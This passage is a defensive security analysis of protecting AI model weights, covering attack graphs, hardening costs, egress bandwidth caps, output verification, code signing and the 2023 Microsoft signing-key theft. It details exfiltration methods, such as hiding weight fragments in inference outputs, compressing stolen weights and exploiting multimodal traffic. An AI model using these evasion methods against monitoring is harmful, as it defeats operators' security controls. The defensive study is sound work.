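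Companies pay for measures, and one measure may stop several actions. Jha and colleagues suggested first finding a small set of actions, then finding the fewest measures that cover it. Sheyner pointed out that this can fail badly, because the available measures may not cover the chosen actions even if they cover another critical set. In the weights example, the greedy algorithm picks e, which occurs in both attacks. If the company's customers need the outbound channel and no measure can close it, the second step has no solution, even though measures against a and k would have stopped both attacks. Sheyner fixed this by running the greedy algorithm directly on the measures, which restores the same kind of guarantee.

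### Removing causes instead of consequences

A company can't directly control some of the things an attacker needs, such as a password. But it can change the facts that let the attacker get them, such as an unpatched program or a service that anyone can reach. *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* (Noel, Jajodia and colleagues, 2003) therefore looks for sets of starting conditions to change, meaning facts about the network that are true before the attack begins.

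The patent *Methods and systems for determining hardening strategies* (Albanese, Jajodia and Noel, 2015) describes a network in which blocking two remote logins would, in theory, protect the target. One of these logins works if the target trusts another machine and the attacker has a user account on that machine. Earlier steps of the attack produce both conditions, so the administrator cannot turn either off directly and has to act on the services that made those steps possible.

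The analyst starts from the goal and replaces each condition with whatever can cause it, until only starting conditions remain. The result is a formula. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker reaches the goal $g$ if

$$g = p + qr + qs.$$

The attacker needs p, or both q and r, or both q and s. The defender wants $g$ to be false. With a bar for "not", the derivation is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar g &= \overline{p + qr + qs} \\
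&= \bar p \cdot \overline{qr} \cdot \overline{qs} \\
&= \bar p\,(\bar q + \bar r)(\bar q + \bar s) \\
&= \bar p\,(\bar q + \bar r\,\bar s) \\
&= \bar p\,\bar q + \bar p\,\bar r\,\bar s.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line requires all three attacks to fail. The third line follows because an attack with two requirements fails if either is missing. In the fourth line, removing q satisfies both brackets, and a defender who keeps q has to remove both r and s. Multiplying out gives the two minimal hardening sets, {p, q} and {p, r, s}.

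To use the method on the weights, we have to read the letters in $T$ as facts that the company can change. For example, e could mean that the servers with the weights can send large amounts of data out, and a that one administrator's credential is enough to read the weights. Likewise, k could mean that the signing key sits in a file that an intruder can copy, and d that one engineer can deploy code without a second person's approval. Then

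$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar T &= \overline{e\,(a + kd)} \\
&= \bar e + \overline{a + kd} \\
&= \bar e + \bar a \cdot \overline{kd} \\
&= \bar e + \bar a\,(\bar k + \bar d) \\
&= \bar e + \bar a\,\bar k + \bar a\,\bar d.
\end{aligned}
$$

The company has three minimal sets to choose from:

| Set to remove | Cost | Why the credential attack fails | Why the signed-code attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| {e} | 6 | No way out for the weights | No way out for the weights |
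| {a, k} | 3 + 2 = 5 | No usable credential | No signing key |
| {a, d} | 3 + 4 = 7 | No usable credential | No deployment access |

### How much depends on the cost estimates

The set {a, k} wins by 1. If $c_e$, $c_a$, $c_k$ and $c_d$ are the four costs, it is the cheapest as long as

$$c_a + c_k < c_e \quad\text{and}\quad c_k < c_d.$$

If protecting the signing key costs 3.5 instead of 2, the total for {a, k} rises to 6.5, and closing the outbound channel for 6 becomes the better choice. Several small errors together can also reverse the ranking. If a and k each cost 10% more than expected and e costs 10% less, the totals become 5.5 and 5.4. Few companies can estimate the cost of a security project to within 10%, especially if it includes lost convenience.

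Errors in the estimates are much less likely to change the choice between k and d, because the cost of protecting the key would have to double to match the cost of restricting deployment access. A company should therefore focus on improving its estimates of e, a and k. A better estimate of d matters only if the true cost might be below 2.

Costs also depend on which conditions the company can change together. Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012), in *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs*, note that patching many systems may cost nearly the same as patching one. In the network from their patent, an administrator can make the target safe by removing either two starting conditions or three. Removing the two requires shutting down the file-transfer service on the target, which legitimate users need, and costs 20. Blocking all traffic from the attacker's machine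 removes the other three in a single action, which costs 10. A calculation that priced each condition separately could easily have preferred the smaller set. (An attacker who can switch to a different machine would make the cheaper action much less useful.)

### When the exact answer takes too long

The derivation above can be done by hand for four letters, but the number of hardening sets can grow very quickly. If there are 20 separate attacks, each with two requirements of its own, the defender can block each attack by removing either requirement, which gives more than a million minimal sets. Islam, in *A Heuristic Approach to Network Hardening Using Attack Graphs*, looked for rules of thumb that avoid the full logical calculation.

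Albanese and colleagues work forwards from the starting conditions and keep only the few cheapest plans for each point of the graph. In one of their examples, an attacker can reach the goal in two ways. One action blocks only the first way, another blocks only the second, and each costs 10. A third action blocks both and costs 18. If the algorithm keeps one plan per point, it chooses the cheapest action for each way, for a total cost of 20. If it keeps two, it finds the plan that costs 18.

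For suitable settings, the algorithm's running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the graph. The resulting plan blocks every modelled attack but may cost more than necessary. If the algorithm keeps only one plan, the worst-case ratio to the lowest cost is $b^{h/2}$, where $b$ is the number of arrows into a point and $h$ is the depth of the graph. With three arrows into each point and a depth of eight, the ratio is 81. Albanese and colleagues report that the ratio is much smaller in practice, but a company using their algorithm has to rely on that experience, because the bound guarantees very little.

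Another approach uses a MaxSAT solver to find the exact answer, with no guarantee of how long it will take. The solver is a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of logical requirements with the lowest total penalty. *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) explains how to translate the formula for the solver. For the model weights, the solver would be required to make $T$ false, with penalties of 6, 3, 2 and 4 for changing e, a, k and d respectively. The lowest total penalty is 5, for changing a and k.

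*Assessing Cyber-Physical Security in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach to protections that cover several things at once. It addressed the mathematically equivalent task of finding the easiest way for an attacker to disable a piece of industrial equipment. In its example, the attacker can disable either a software component in a locked container, which takes 7 units of effort, or two sensors that back each other up. Getting past a fence takes 3 units, and defeating an alarm on one of the sensors takes 2. If each sensor had its own fence, disabling both would take 8 units, and the software component would be the easier target. But a single fence surrounds both sensors, so the attacker has to get past it only once, and disabling both takes 5 units.

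Barrère and colleagues tested their program on artificial graphs with up to 10,000 points and found the method feasible on a laptop. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) contains 80 problems of this kind with the best solution to each, so others can check their own solvers. A solver that does well on these tests could still run for days on some company networks. If it finishes, its answer is the true minimum for the formula it was given.

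### When the budget is too small to block everything

A company with a budget of 4 can't afford any of the three sets in the weights example, but it can still choose the purchase that would help most. According to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), researchers commonly frame hardening this way, as reducing the attacker's opportunities as far as a limited budget allows. This approach no longer guarantees that every modelled attack is blocked.

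One way to compare the attacks that stay open is by the attacker's chance of success. Guo, Neumann and colleagues, who study identity systems, assume that the attacker takes the path with the highest chance. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of finding an outbound channel, a 40% chance of getting the credential (a), a 20% chance of stealing the signing key (k) and a 50% chance of getting deployment access (d), all independent. The credential attack then succeeds 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4) and the signed-code attack 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). Blocking a, at a cost of 3, leaves only the 5% attack. Blocking k or d leaves the 20% attack open, so a is the best purchase within this budget.

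Jha and colleagues made a similar comparison for their two-machine network, also with invented probabilities. The intruder had a 20% chance of taking over the database machine unnoticed. An alarm system on that machine reduced the chance to 16%, whereas one that monitored traffic between the two machines reduced it to 2.5%.

These calculations get harder if the attacker can change plans after a failure. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) considers an attacker who may try one group of controls, leave it for another and come back later. The paper proves that finding the exact value of such a contest is weakly NP-hard once the graph mixes "any of these" with "all of these", even if no group contains more than two controls. ("Weakly" means that the difficulty depends on the numbers in the problem being very large or precise.)

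Khubiev, Kholodov and Petrenko (2026), in *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation*, chose patches within a budget either to cut off the targets or to make every remaining attack cost at least a set minimum. One of their exact methods avoids listing all attacks in advance. It picks a set of patches, searches for an attack still below that minimum, adds it to the attacks the patches must address, and repeats. They used the exact answers to check faster heuristics, which found an optimal set of patches in 12 of 16 runs on one small network. Their model leaves out steps with several preconditions, so it could not represent the attack that needs both k and d.

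The best purchase on a small budget may not be part of the best complete plan. If protecting the signing key costs 4 instead of 2, a company with a budget of 4 should still block a, given the probabilities above. But the cheapest complete plan is now to close the outbound channel for 6, which doesn't require blocking a. A company that has already spent 3 on a can complete its protection by blocking k or d for another 4, bringing the total to 7. A company that expects more money next year should work out the complete plan before it spends this year's budget.

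## Limits on how much data can leave

In the last example, closing the outbound channel stopped both attacks. A company that sells access to a model can't do that, because the model's answers to customers leave through the same channel. It can instead set an egress limit, which is a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes and the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a cap can delay a thief for months while customers hardly notice it.

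### One boundary for every network theft

Whether an attacker gets in with a stolen password, a bribed administrator or code planted in the build pipeline, weights that leave over the network cross the same boundary. Five of the seven paths in the ten-point example go out through the gateway, and so would any network route that the analyst forgot to draw. A cap on the data leaving through the gateway therefore also slows attacks that use those missing routes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in.

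A cap also works without anyone recognising the theft, because it slows all outgoing traffic, including stolen weights. An alarm has to tell stolen weights from ordinary traffic, and a skilled attacker will try to make the two look alike.

A cap on outgoing data is weaker than a block because it only slows the thief. In cut analysis, a block deletes the arrow from the gateway to the outside, but a cap leaves the arrow in place and adds a delay. A cap works as well as a block only if the stolen model would lose its value before the transfer finished, or if the company is very likely to catch the thief by then.

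### The bandwidth rule in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues build their draft standard around a hard cap on how fast data can leave. They place the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no outside connections. Any machine that needs direct access to the weights, whether to train, run or study the model, must be inside an enclave, and each enclave occupies a single facility. Hardware enforces the cap on each enclave, and the cap should hold even if an attacker has bypassed the other protections against data theft unnoticed.

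The rule assumes that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. If they aren't, the company needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to keep the outputs small. A company can move data-hungry systems into the enclave, combine results before sending them, or strip out the "thinking" text that a model writes before its answer. It can also have the protected model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and have less capable models outside the enclave carry it out.

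The draft gives no figure for the cap. Each company has to set its own based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, and Thiergart and colleagues list the thresholds among their open questions. Their network serves a company's own research and has no systems that the public can reach, so the size assumption is far easier to meet than it would be for a public chatbot.

### Anthropic's egress controls

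Anthropic has had a form of egress limit since at least May 2025, when its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures. ASL-3 is the company's own tier of protection, aimed mainly at attackers without state backing. In a longer report that month, Anthropic described the egress limit as more experimental than its other main measures, many of which follow established practice.

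This early version relied partly on detection, because the company's systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. It also reported that, as a side benefit, setting limits had forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems. According to the longer report, the company might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

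In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress controls first among ten notable measures. It said only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Its protections still did not aim to cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel attack methods. That account may be out of date. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the appendix on weight security was among the parts of the August report that changed because of concerns about AI and cyberattacks.

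Anthropic's latest statement, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), dates from 19 October and covers isolation rather than the cap. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done less work on the physical security that such environments would need.

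Anthropic's public descriptions don't include how many bytes per second can leave, and the company redacts details that might help attackers, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take.

### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple formula for it. They assume that the attacker already has full access to the weights on an inference server but can't carry a drive out of the building. The company inspects outgoing traffic, so only a small part of it can carry stolen data. The number of days needed is

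$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s},$$

where $M$ is the size of the model, $c$ is the fraction of that size left after compression, $E$ is the amount of data each user receives per day, $N$ is the number of user accounts the attacker controls, and $s$ is the share of that data that can carry stolen weights. The denominator is the attacker's usable data per day. If the company has a fixed chance $p$ of detecting the theft on any given day, the attacker succeeds with probability

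$$P = (1-p)^T.$$

Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the company caps outgoing data at 1 megabyte per second, or 86.4 gigabytes per day. The attacker can use 1% of that, or 0.864 gigabytes per day, and each day the company has a 1% chance of noticing. The first two rows of the table show this case with and without compression, and each later row changes something else.

| Case | Days needed | Chance of success |
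|---|---|---|
| No compression | 2,315 | Below 1 in 10 billion |
| 16-fold compression | 145 | 23% |
| 16-fold compression, cap halved | 289 | 5% |
| 16-fold compression, daily chance of detection halved | 145 | 48% |
| No compression, all traffic usable | 23 | 79% |
| 16-fold compression, all traffic usable | 1.4 | 99% |

Without compression, the cap would almost always prevent the theft, because it would take more than six years and the model would probably be obsolete by then. With 16-fold compression, the theft takes less than five months and succeeds almost one time in four. The company could offset the compression by making the cap 16 times tighter, if its customers can tolerate that limit.

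The bottom two rows show how much the cap achieves by itself. If the attacker could use all outgoing traffic, the cap would guarantee a delay of only 23 days, or less than a day and a half with compression. The rest of the delay comes from the assumption that inspection limits the usable share to 1%. Most of the protection in this example therefore depends on detection, although the cap itself needs none.

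A company that didn't want to rely on inspection would need a much lower cap. To make stealing compressed weights take a year, it could let out only about 4 kilobytes per second, enough to send about 11,000 people ten pages of uncompressed text each per day. An AI company's own staff could work within that limit, but it would be too low for a public chatbot.

The value of $p$ is a guess, and Brown and colleagues use 0.1%. They note that their model doesn't account for how greater activity, or the computation needed to compress the weights on a hacked server, might expose an attacker. Both omissions make theft look easier than it is.

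### How far the weights can shrink

Companies routinely compress models to run them more cheaply, but those copies have to work well immediately. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. Brown and colleagues tested how much extra compression this allows on two small open Qwen2 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (individual weights). Both normally use 16 bits per parameter. The researchers tested the compressed and repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

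| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | MMLU score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| | 1.5 | 10.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 |

The claim of 16-fold compression with little loss is based on the smaller model at 1.15 bits, where the true ratio is closer to 14. The larger model lost more at milder compression, but it also got much less repair training (50 million tokens against a billion), so the comparison is weak evidence of how size affects the loss. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the recovered ability must have come from the compressed weights rather than the repair training.

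The new method helped most at extreme compression. At 1.5 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.5 points higher than with AQLM, a leading existing method. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the two methods scored about the same.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that 160-fold compression might be possible for Llama-3-70B. This is an extrapolation, because they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not run a full evaluation of the compressed model. The match stayed good down to 0.1 bits per parameter. In the Pythia family of models, it improved as the models got larger, which also suggests that large models compress better. However, their example of a frontier model has 1.8 trillion parameters, more than 25 times as many as Llama-3-70B, and these results don't give a reliable compression ratio for a model of that size. MMLU is also a poor guide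 to whether a repaired copy could still do long research or programming tasks, which may be what the thief wanted it for.

How much a thief can compress the weights also depends on their starting format. A 16-fold reduction is measured from 16 bits per parameter, but companies commonly serve models already shrunk to half or a quarter of that. If the 2-terabyte file in the example already uses 8 bits per parameter, reducing it to 1.15 bits makes it only seven times smaller. The theft then takes 333 days, and its chance of success falls from 23% to 3.5%.

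A defender should probably still plan for strong compression, because the attacker chooses the method and methods improve. Making the weights harder to compress has not helped much so far. Brown and colleagues retrained a small model to resist compression, which made compression 3–10% less effective and would lengthen the 145-day theft by 4 to 15 days. They also tried changing the weights at regular intervals, without affecting what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could undo this for a single layer, although recovering a whole model was much harder.

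They prefer a hidden watermark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it to a layer takes a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, though they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark can help a company recognise a stolen copy and find out which server it came from, but it doesn't slow a theft.

### Checking outputs against the model

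In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the share of traffic that an attacker can use to send out weights. The attacker they consider controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token, then uses a random number to pick one. If the company fixes the random numbers, the same model and prompt should produce almost exactly the same answer every time. A hacked server would have to change some tokens to smuggle data out in its answers, and a separate, isolated server can recalculate the correct answer and flag the differences.

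Even honest servers don't always choose the same token, because tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change the result. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each token would have been on an honest server, and work out how much data an attacker could hide within the differences the checker has to tolerate.

Researchers tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out about 1 terabyte of data a day, the time needed to steal the weights rises from about one day to more than 200.

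That gain is measured against an attacker who could use all the traffic. In the 2-terabyte example, inspection had already cut the usable share to 1%, so cutting it to 0.5% would only double the time needed to steal the compressed weights, from 145 days to 289. The larger benefit is that the company would no longer have to guess the share. Simpler filters, which look for strange characters or improbable sentences, still let a skilled attacker hide a lot of data, and the amount is hard to estimate.

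Users get the same answers as before. The company pays for extra machines, but checking an answer costs less than writing it because a server can process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token, which is typically three to ten times faster. Rinberg and colleagues describe the added cost as minimal. False alarms could be a bigger burden. The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. Over a million honest checks, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would mean 100.

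The method works only if the attacker has not also taken over the checking server. It gives no protection if the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because its output would then match the expected output.

An Anthropic employee co-wrote the paper, and the company has since built something similar. Its October 2026 roadmap describes a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also began signing all the token traffic inside its systems, which exposed one harmless and extremely rare fault. In an earlier statement of the goal, the company said it wanted the prototype mainly to detect attackers who modify a model. It has published no figures on how much the prototype would slow a theft.

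### Compressing the legitimate traffic

Compression can also help the defender. If answers to users take up less space, the company can lower its cap on outgoing data without sending fewer answers. Text is usually much easier to compress than weights. In their 2026 paper, Rinberg and colleagues tested three ways to compress text and measured the compressed size as a fraction of the original answer's size, counting about 17 bits per token.

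| Method | Fraction of original size | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Exact compression with a general language model | 0.18 | The original text |
| Exact compression with a model adapted to the topic | 0.10 | The original text |
| Short rewrite, then compression | 0.03–0.04 | A shorter text |
| Ten yes/no answers | 0.0006–0.004 | An answer written by a weaker model |

The exact methods need the same small language model at both ends. The sender transmits only what the small model could not predict, and ordinary prose contains little of that. Gzip, a standard compression program, reached only 0.77 on the same chat data. Adapting the small model to topics such as programming or fiction roughly halved the size again, even though the system had to guess the topic from the user's question.

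A company that had been sending plain tokens could use this to make its cap ten times tighter. In the 2-terabyte example, a thief with 16-fold compression would then need 1,447 days instead of 145, if the usable share of traffic stayed at 1%. But both ends have to calculate exactly the same probabilities, so the rounding differences that complicate output checking can make an answer unreadable to the user.

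Asking the model to restate its answer as briefly as possible reduces the data further. On competition mathematics problems, the compressed rewrites were about half the size of compressed ordinary answers. Choosing the most compressible of several answers changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. Rinberg and colleagues did not measure whether the shorter texts were as clear or complete, and a user who wants a detailed explanation may be worse off.

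In the most extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and generates up to ten yes/no questions about it, such as whether a particular step is correct. A large model answers them, and only these replies have to leave the protected system. The small model then uses them to revise its draft for the user. Of the problems that only the large model could solve unaided, the small model solved 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones with this method.

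Those figures overstate the method's benefit. When the small model answered its own questions, it did almost as well on many tests. On school mathematics it recovered 19% of the problems by itself and 23% with the large model's help. On harder competition problems it did better alone, with 11% against 7%. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the small model check its work, which requires no outgoing data from the large model. The large model also had the correct answers when it replied, which it would not have in a real service. All the tests had answers that a program could mark, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform on writing or advice.

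Still, the idea fits the SL5 draft's suggestion that the protected model send out plans for weaker models to carry out. A company could put the tightest cap on its most capable model and have a weaker model outside write the full answers. But the same compression would help anyone trying to copy a model's abilities through its answers to learn more from each bit.

### Where the cap does not bind

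Portable drives bypass the network, so a cap on the gateway doesn't limit what they can carry. This is why the minimum cut in the ten-point example had to include both the gateway and the step of carrying a drive out of the building. The SL5 draft requires companies to use encrypted physical media to move anything that exceeds the cap. A company that follows it needs a routine for carrying very large files out of an enclave, and an insider could try to abuse that routine. Thiergart and colleagues address this risk with physical safeguards for the media and a rule that two authorised people must always be present in the rooms that house the systems.

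Training one model in several places causes a similar problem. The sites have to exchange updates to the weights, and these can be as large as the weights, so a link fast enough for training is also fast enough to steal the weights. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead swap updates on physical media once a day, but they concede that such training may be infeasible. They leave open whether encryption could make a long-distance connection safe enough to allow. A company that makes an exception for training adds an uncapped arrow out of the enclave to its attack graph.

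The cap also has to apply to the total data leaving all servers. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabyte per second and the attacker could use all of it, they could take 2 terabytes in a little over three minutes.

Finally, a service that sends out images, sound or video needs a wide channel for its customers. Brown and colleagues estimated the effect for a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes, with 100 million daily users. They assumed that an attacker could control at most 200,000 accounts and use at most a tenth of what those accounts receive. Their figures give these minimum times:

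| What an average user receives per day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The last column assumes slightly more compression than the harshest level they tested, at which the smaller Qwen2 model lost eight points. But even in the first column, adding one image per user per day cuts the time needed by a factor of 51. No plausible compression of legitimate traffic would offset half an hour of video.

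By the same figures, a public service can badly violate the size assumption in the SL5 draft. Ten pages of text for each of 100 million users add up to 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the model. With one image each, the total is 153 terabytes. A cap that allows this traffic would also let an attacker who could use all of it take the whole model in about a day in the first case and about half an hour in the second.

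Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images and speech, and capping the data rate of the link between them. The language model then sends out only text, even when the final product is video. This protects the language model's weights, but the servers that hold the video model's weights still have a link fast enough to carry video.

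## Signing keys and privileged identity systems

An egress limit only blocks, whereas signing keys and privileged identity systems also grant access. An attacker who defeats an egress limit can send data out faster but still has to get hold of the weights some other way. Some signing keys mark code as genuine and others mark login tokens, while a privileged identity system issues the credentials that prove who holds administrator rights. An attacker who captures one of these can approve programs or logins in the company's name on every machine that relies on it. Because they control so much access, these systems are worth defending but also attractive to attackers.

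### Added requirements and added routes

In the earlier example with two attacks, theft required an outbound channel (e) and either an administrator's credential (a) or a code-signing key (k) together with deployment access (d), so $T = e\,(a + kd)$. Without code signing, deployment access would be enough to run malicious code, and the formula would be $e\,(a + d)$. If a thief steals the key, the company has the same protection it would have had without signing, provided it has not dropped other checks since it introduced signing.

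A key that signs login tokens adds a route instead. Let f stand for the ability to forge these tokens. A thief with f can pose as the administrator or as the engineer who deploys software, so f can replace both a and d:

$$
\begin{aligned}
T &= e\,\big((a + f) + k(d + f)\big) \\
&= e\,(a + f + kd + kf) \\
&= e\,(a + f + kd).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line drops $kf$ because a thief who can forge an administrator's login doesn't need the code-signing key. Protecting $a$ and $k$, which was the cheapest plan at a cost of 5, no longer stops every attack. The company must also prevent forgery, and if that costs more than 1, closing the outbound channel at a cost of 6 becomes the cheapest plan.

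Few companies could avoid this risk by doing without a central identity system. If hundreds of servers had separate passwords, an attacker would have hundreds of passwords to target, and any one of them might be enough to steal the weights, because every inference server holds a copy.

### How code signing limits what can run

On a server that accepts only signed code, a program goes through these steps before it runs:

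1. Engineers write the program, and reviewers and automated tests check it.
2. The build pipeline turns the source code into a file that a computer can run. A signing service calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. The server has a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. It recalculates the hash and compares it with the signature.
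4. If anyone has changed the file since step 2, the two don't match and the server refuses to run it.

An intruder on such a server can't simply install a program that reads, compresses and sends out the weights. They have to use software the company has already approved, or find a flaw in it.

Signing does not protect against malicious code that enters the program before step 2, because the service signs that code too. In the ten-point example, an attacker in the build pipeline could deliver hidden code to the inference server with a valid signature. The signature check also depends on the security of the machine that runs it, so an attacker who controls the server's operating system may be able to turn it off.

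The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues deals with the second weakness by putting the check in the AI accelerators, the chips that run the model. Accelerators in a weight enclave would verify all code before executing it, down to the small programs for individual calculations. They would reject firmware, the chip's built-in control software, unless the manufacturer had signed it, even if an attacker fully controlled the host computer. This makes the manufacturer's signing key another control that grants access, and the AI company has no say in how well the manufacturer guards it.

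Inside the enclaves, the draft permits only approved programs, which the company must first test and sign. It also bans interactive coding there, so a researcher can't type a command and immediately run it next to the weights. Applying that ban everywhere would slow research a great deal, so outside the enclaves the draft lets AI models run their own experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code.

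The draft requires each accelerator to keep its cryptographic keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer can't read. Those keys encrypt data and prove the chip's identity. For the key the company uses to sign the code that runs on the chips, the draft refers to SC-12, the entry on key management in the US government's catalogue of security controls, but version 0.1 contains no guidance of its own under that entry.

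### When two approvals are really one

The draft also requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on protected models or on the keys that guard them. At least one of them must hold the highest of the draft's five personnel clearances. In the formula, the single credential $a$ becomes the product $a_1 a_2$, so bribing or hacking one administrator is no longer enough.

A captured identity system can undo this. If both people approve by logging in, a thief who can forge tokens can log in as each of them, and f alone satisfies both requirements. The draft allows companies to enforce the rule with an approval workflow or with split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a cryptographic secret. Split knowledge is safer here because a forged login does not reveal the missing part of the secret. A workflow gives comparable protection only if it checks something outside the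 identity system, such as a hardware key that each approver carries.

Thiergart and colleagues warn of another attack that needs no stolen key or forged approval. In what they call a composition attack, an attacker who controls the host computer might combine authorised operations, each harmless on its own, into a sequence that leaks data. Suppose one approved program copies part of the model to a work area for a routine calculation, and another sends the contents of that work area out as a result. Both pass the signature check, but running them in the wrong order could send out a piece of the weights.

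The draft describes two possible defences against composition attacks. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or the company could merge several operations into larger programs and verify that these leak nothing, even in combination. According to the draft, current commercial accelerators have no mechanism against such attacks, and it is an open question whether either defence is practical for training and research. An attack graph that shows obtaining the signing key as the only way to misuse code on an accelerator would omit these attacks.

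### How one login opens many machines

The usual way for an attacker to reach an identity system is to collect logins on the way there. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, explain this with Kerberos, a widely used system that lets employees log in once and then use many machines:

1. An employee, Alice, enters her password. Her computer exchanges it for a ticket that allows the computer to act on her behalf, and stores the ticket so that she doesn't have to type the password again.
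2. When Alice wants to use another machine, her computer presents the ticket to the identity system and gets a second ticket for that machine.
3. An attacker who takes over Alice's computer can use her stored ticket in the same way. If she has administrator rights on 50 other machines, the attacker can probably take over all 50.
4. The attacker looks for tickets on those machines, or waits for other people to log in to them, and repeats the process.

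Dunagan and colleagues call this an identity snowball attack. It doesn't exploit a flaw in Kerberos, since each ticket works as designed. The attacker needs only one machine to start from and, eventually, an administrator with broad rights who logs in to a compromised computer. Multifactor checks at login don't help much if the attacker uses the ticket afterwards.

### The Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government read e-mail belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, took about 60,000 e-mails from the US State Department alone. It forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board.

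Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys of this type after the manual process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts and should never have opened business or government mailboxes. But Microsoft had started to list consumer and business keys together without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. As a result, the stolen key opened essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted e-mail service.

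Anyone who knew the design could have drawn a graph beforehand with arrows from the key to every consumer mailbox. The key would have been a hub for consumer mail, with a very high shared-path count. But nobody at Microsoft knew of the flaw, so the graph would have lacked arrows to business and government mailboxes. A State Department analyst would have had no reason to put a consumer key on the graph. The key also wasn't a strict choke point, because almost as soon as Microsoft disabled it, the group turned to phishing for the same mailboxes.

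The route to the key would have been far harder to map. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, from an insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption, and nine months later it still didn't know how or when the theft had happened. In 2021, the same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network through the compromised device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the key theft but has no direct evidence. In September 2023, it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory after a failure. It never found a dump that contained the key, and it took six months to correct the announcement.

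An analyst might still have drawn a general arrow from "controls an engineer's account" to "has the signing key", and that may be what happened. But if Microsoft couldn't identify the route with hindsight and its own records, nobody could have been confident of including it in advance.

The remedies that depend least on knowing the route are the ones that limit what a stolen key can do. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended several, and found each of them already in use at one or more large cloud companies:

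| Measure | Microsoft's practice before the attack | Effect on the attack graph |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated storage for keys | Key material insufficiently protected | Closes routes to the key |
| Frequent automatic replacement | Replacement stopped in 2021 | Removes all arrows from a stolen key after, for example, a month |
| Separate keys for each customer | One key for all consumer accounts | Leaves fewer arrows leading out of each key |
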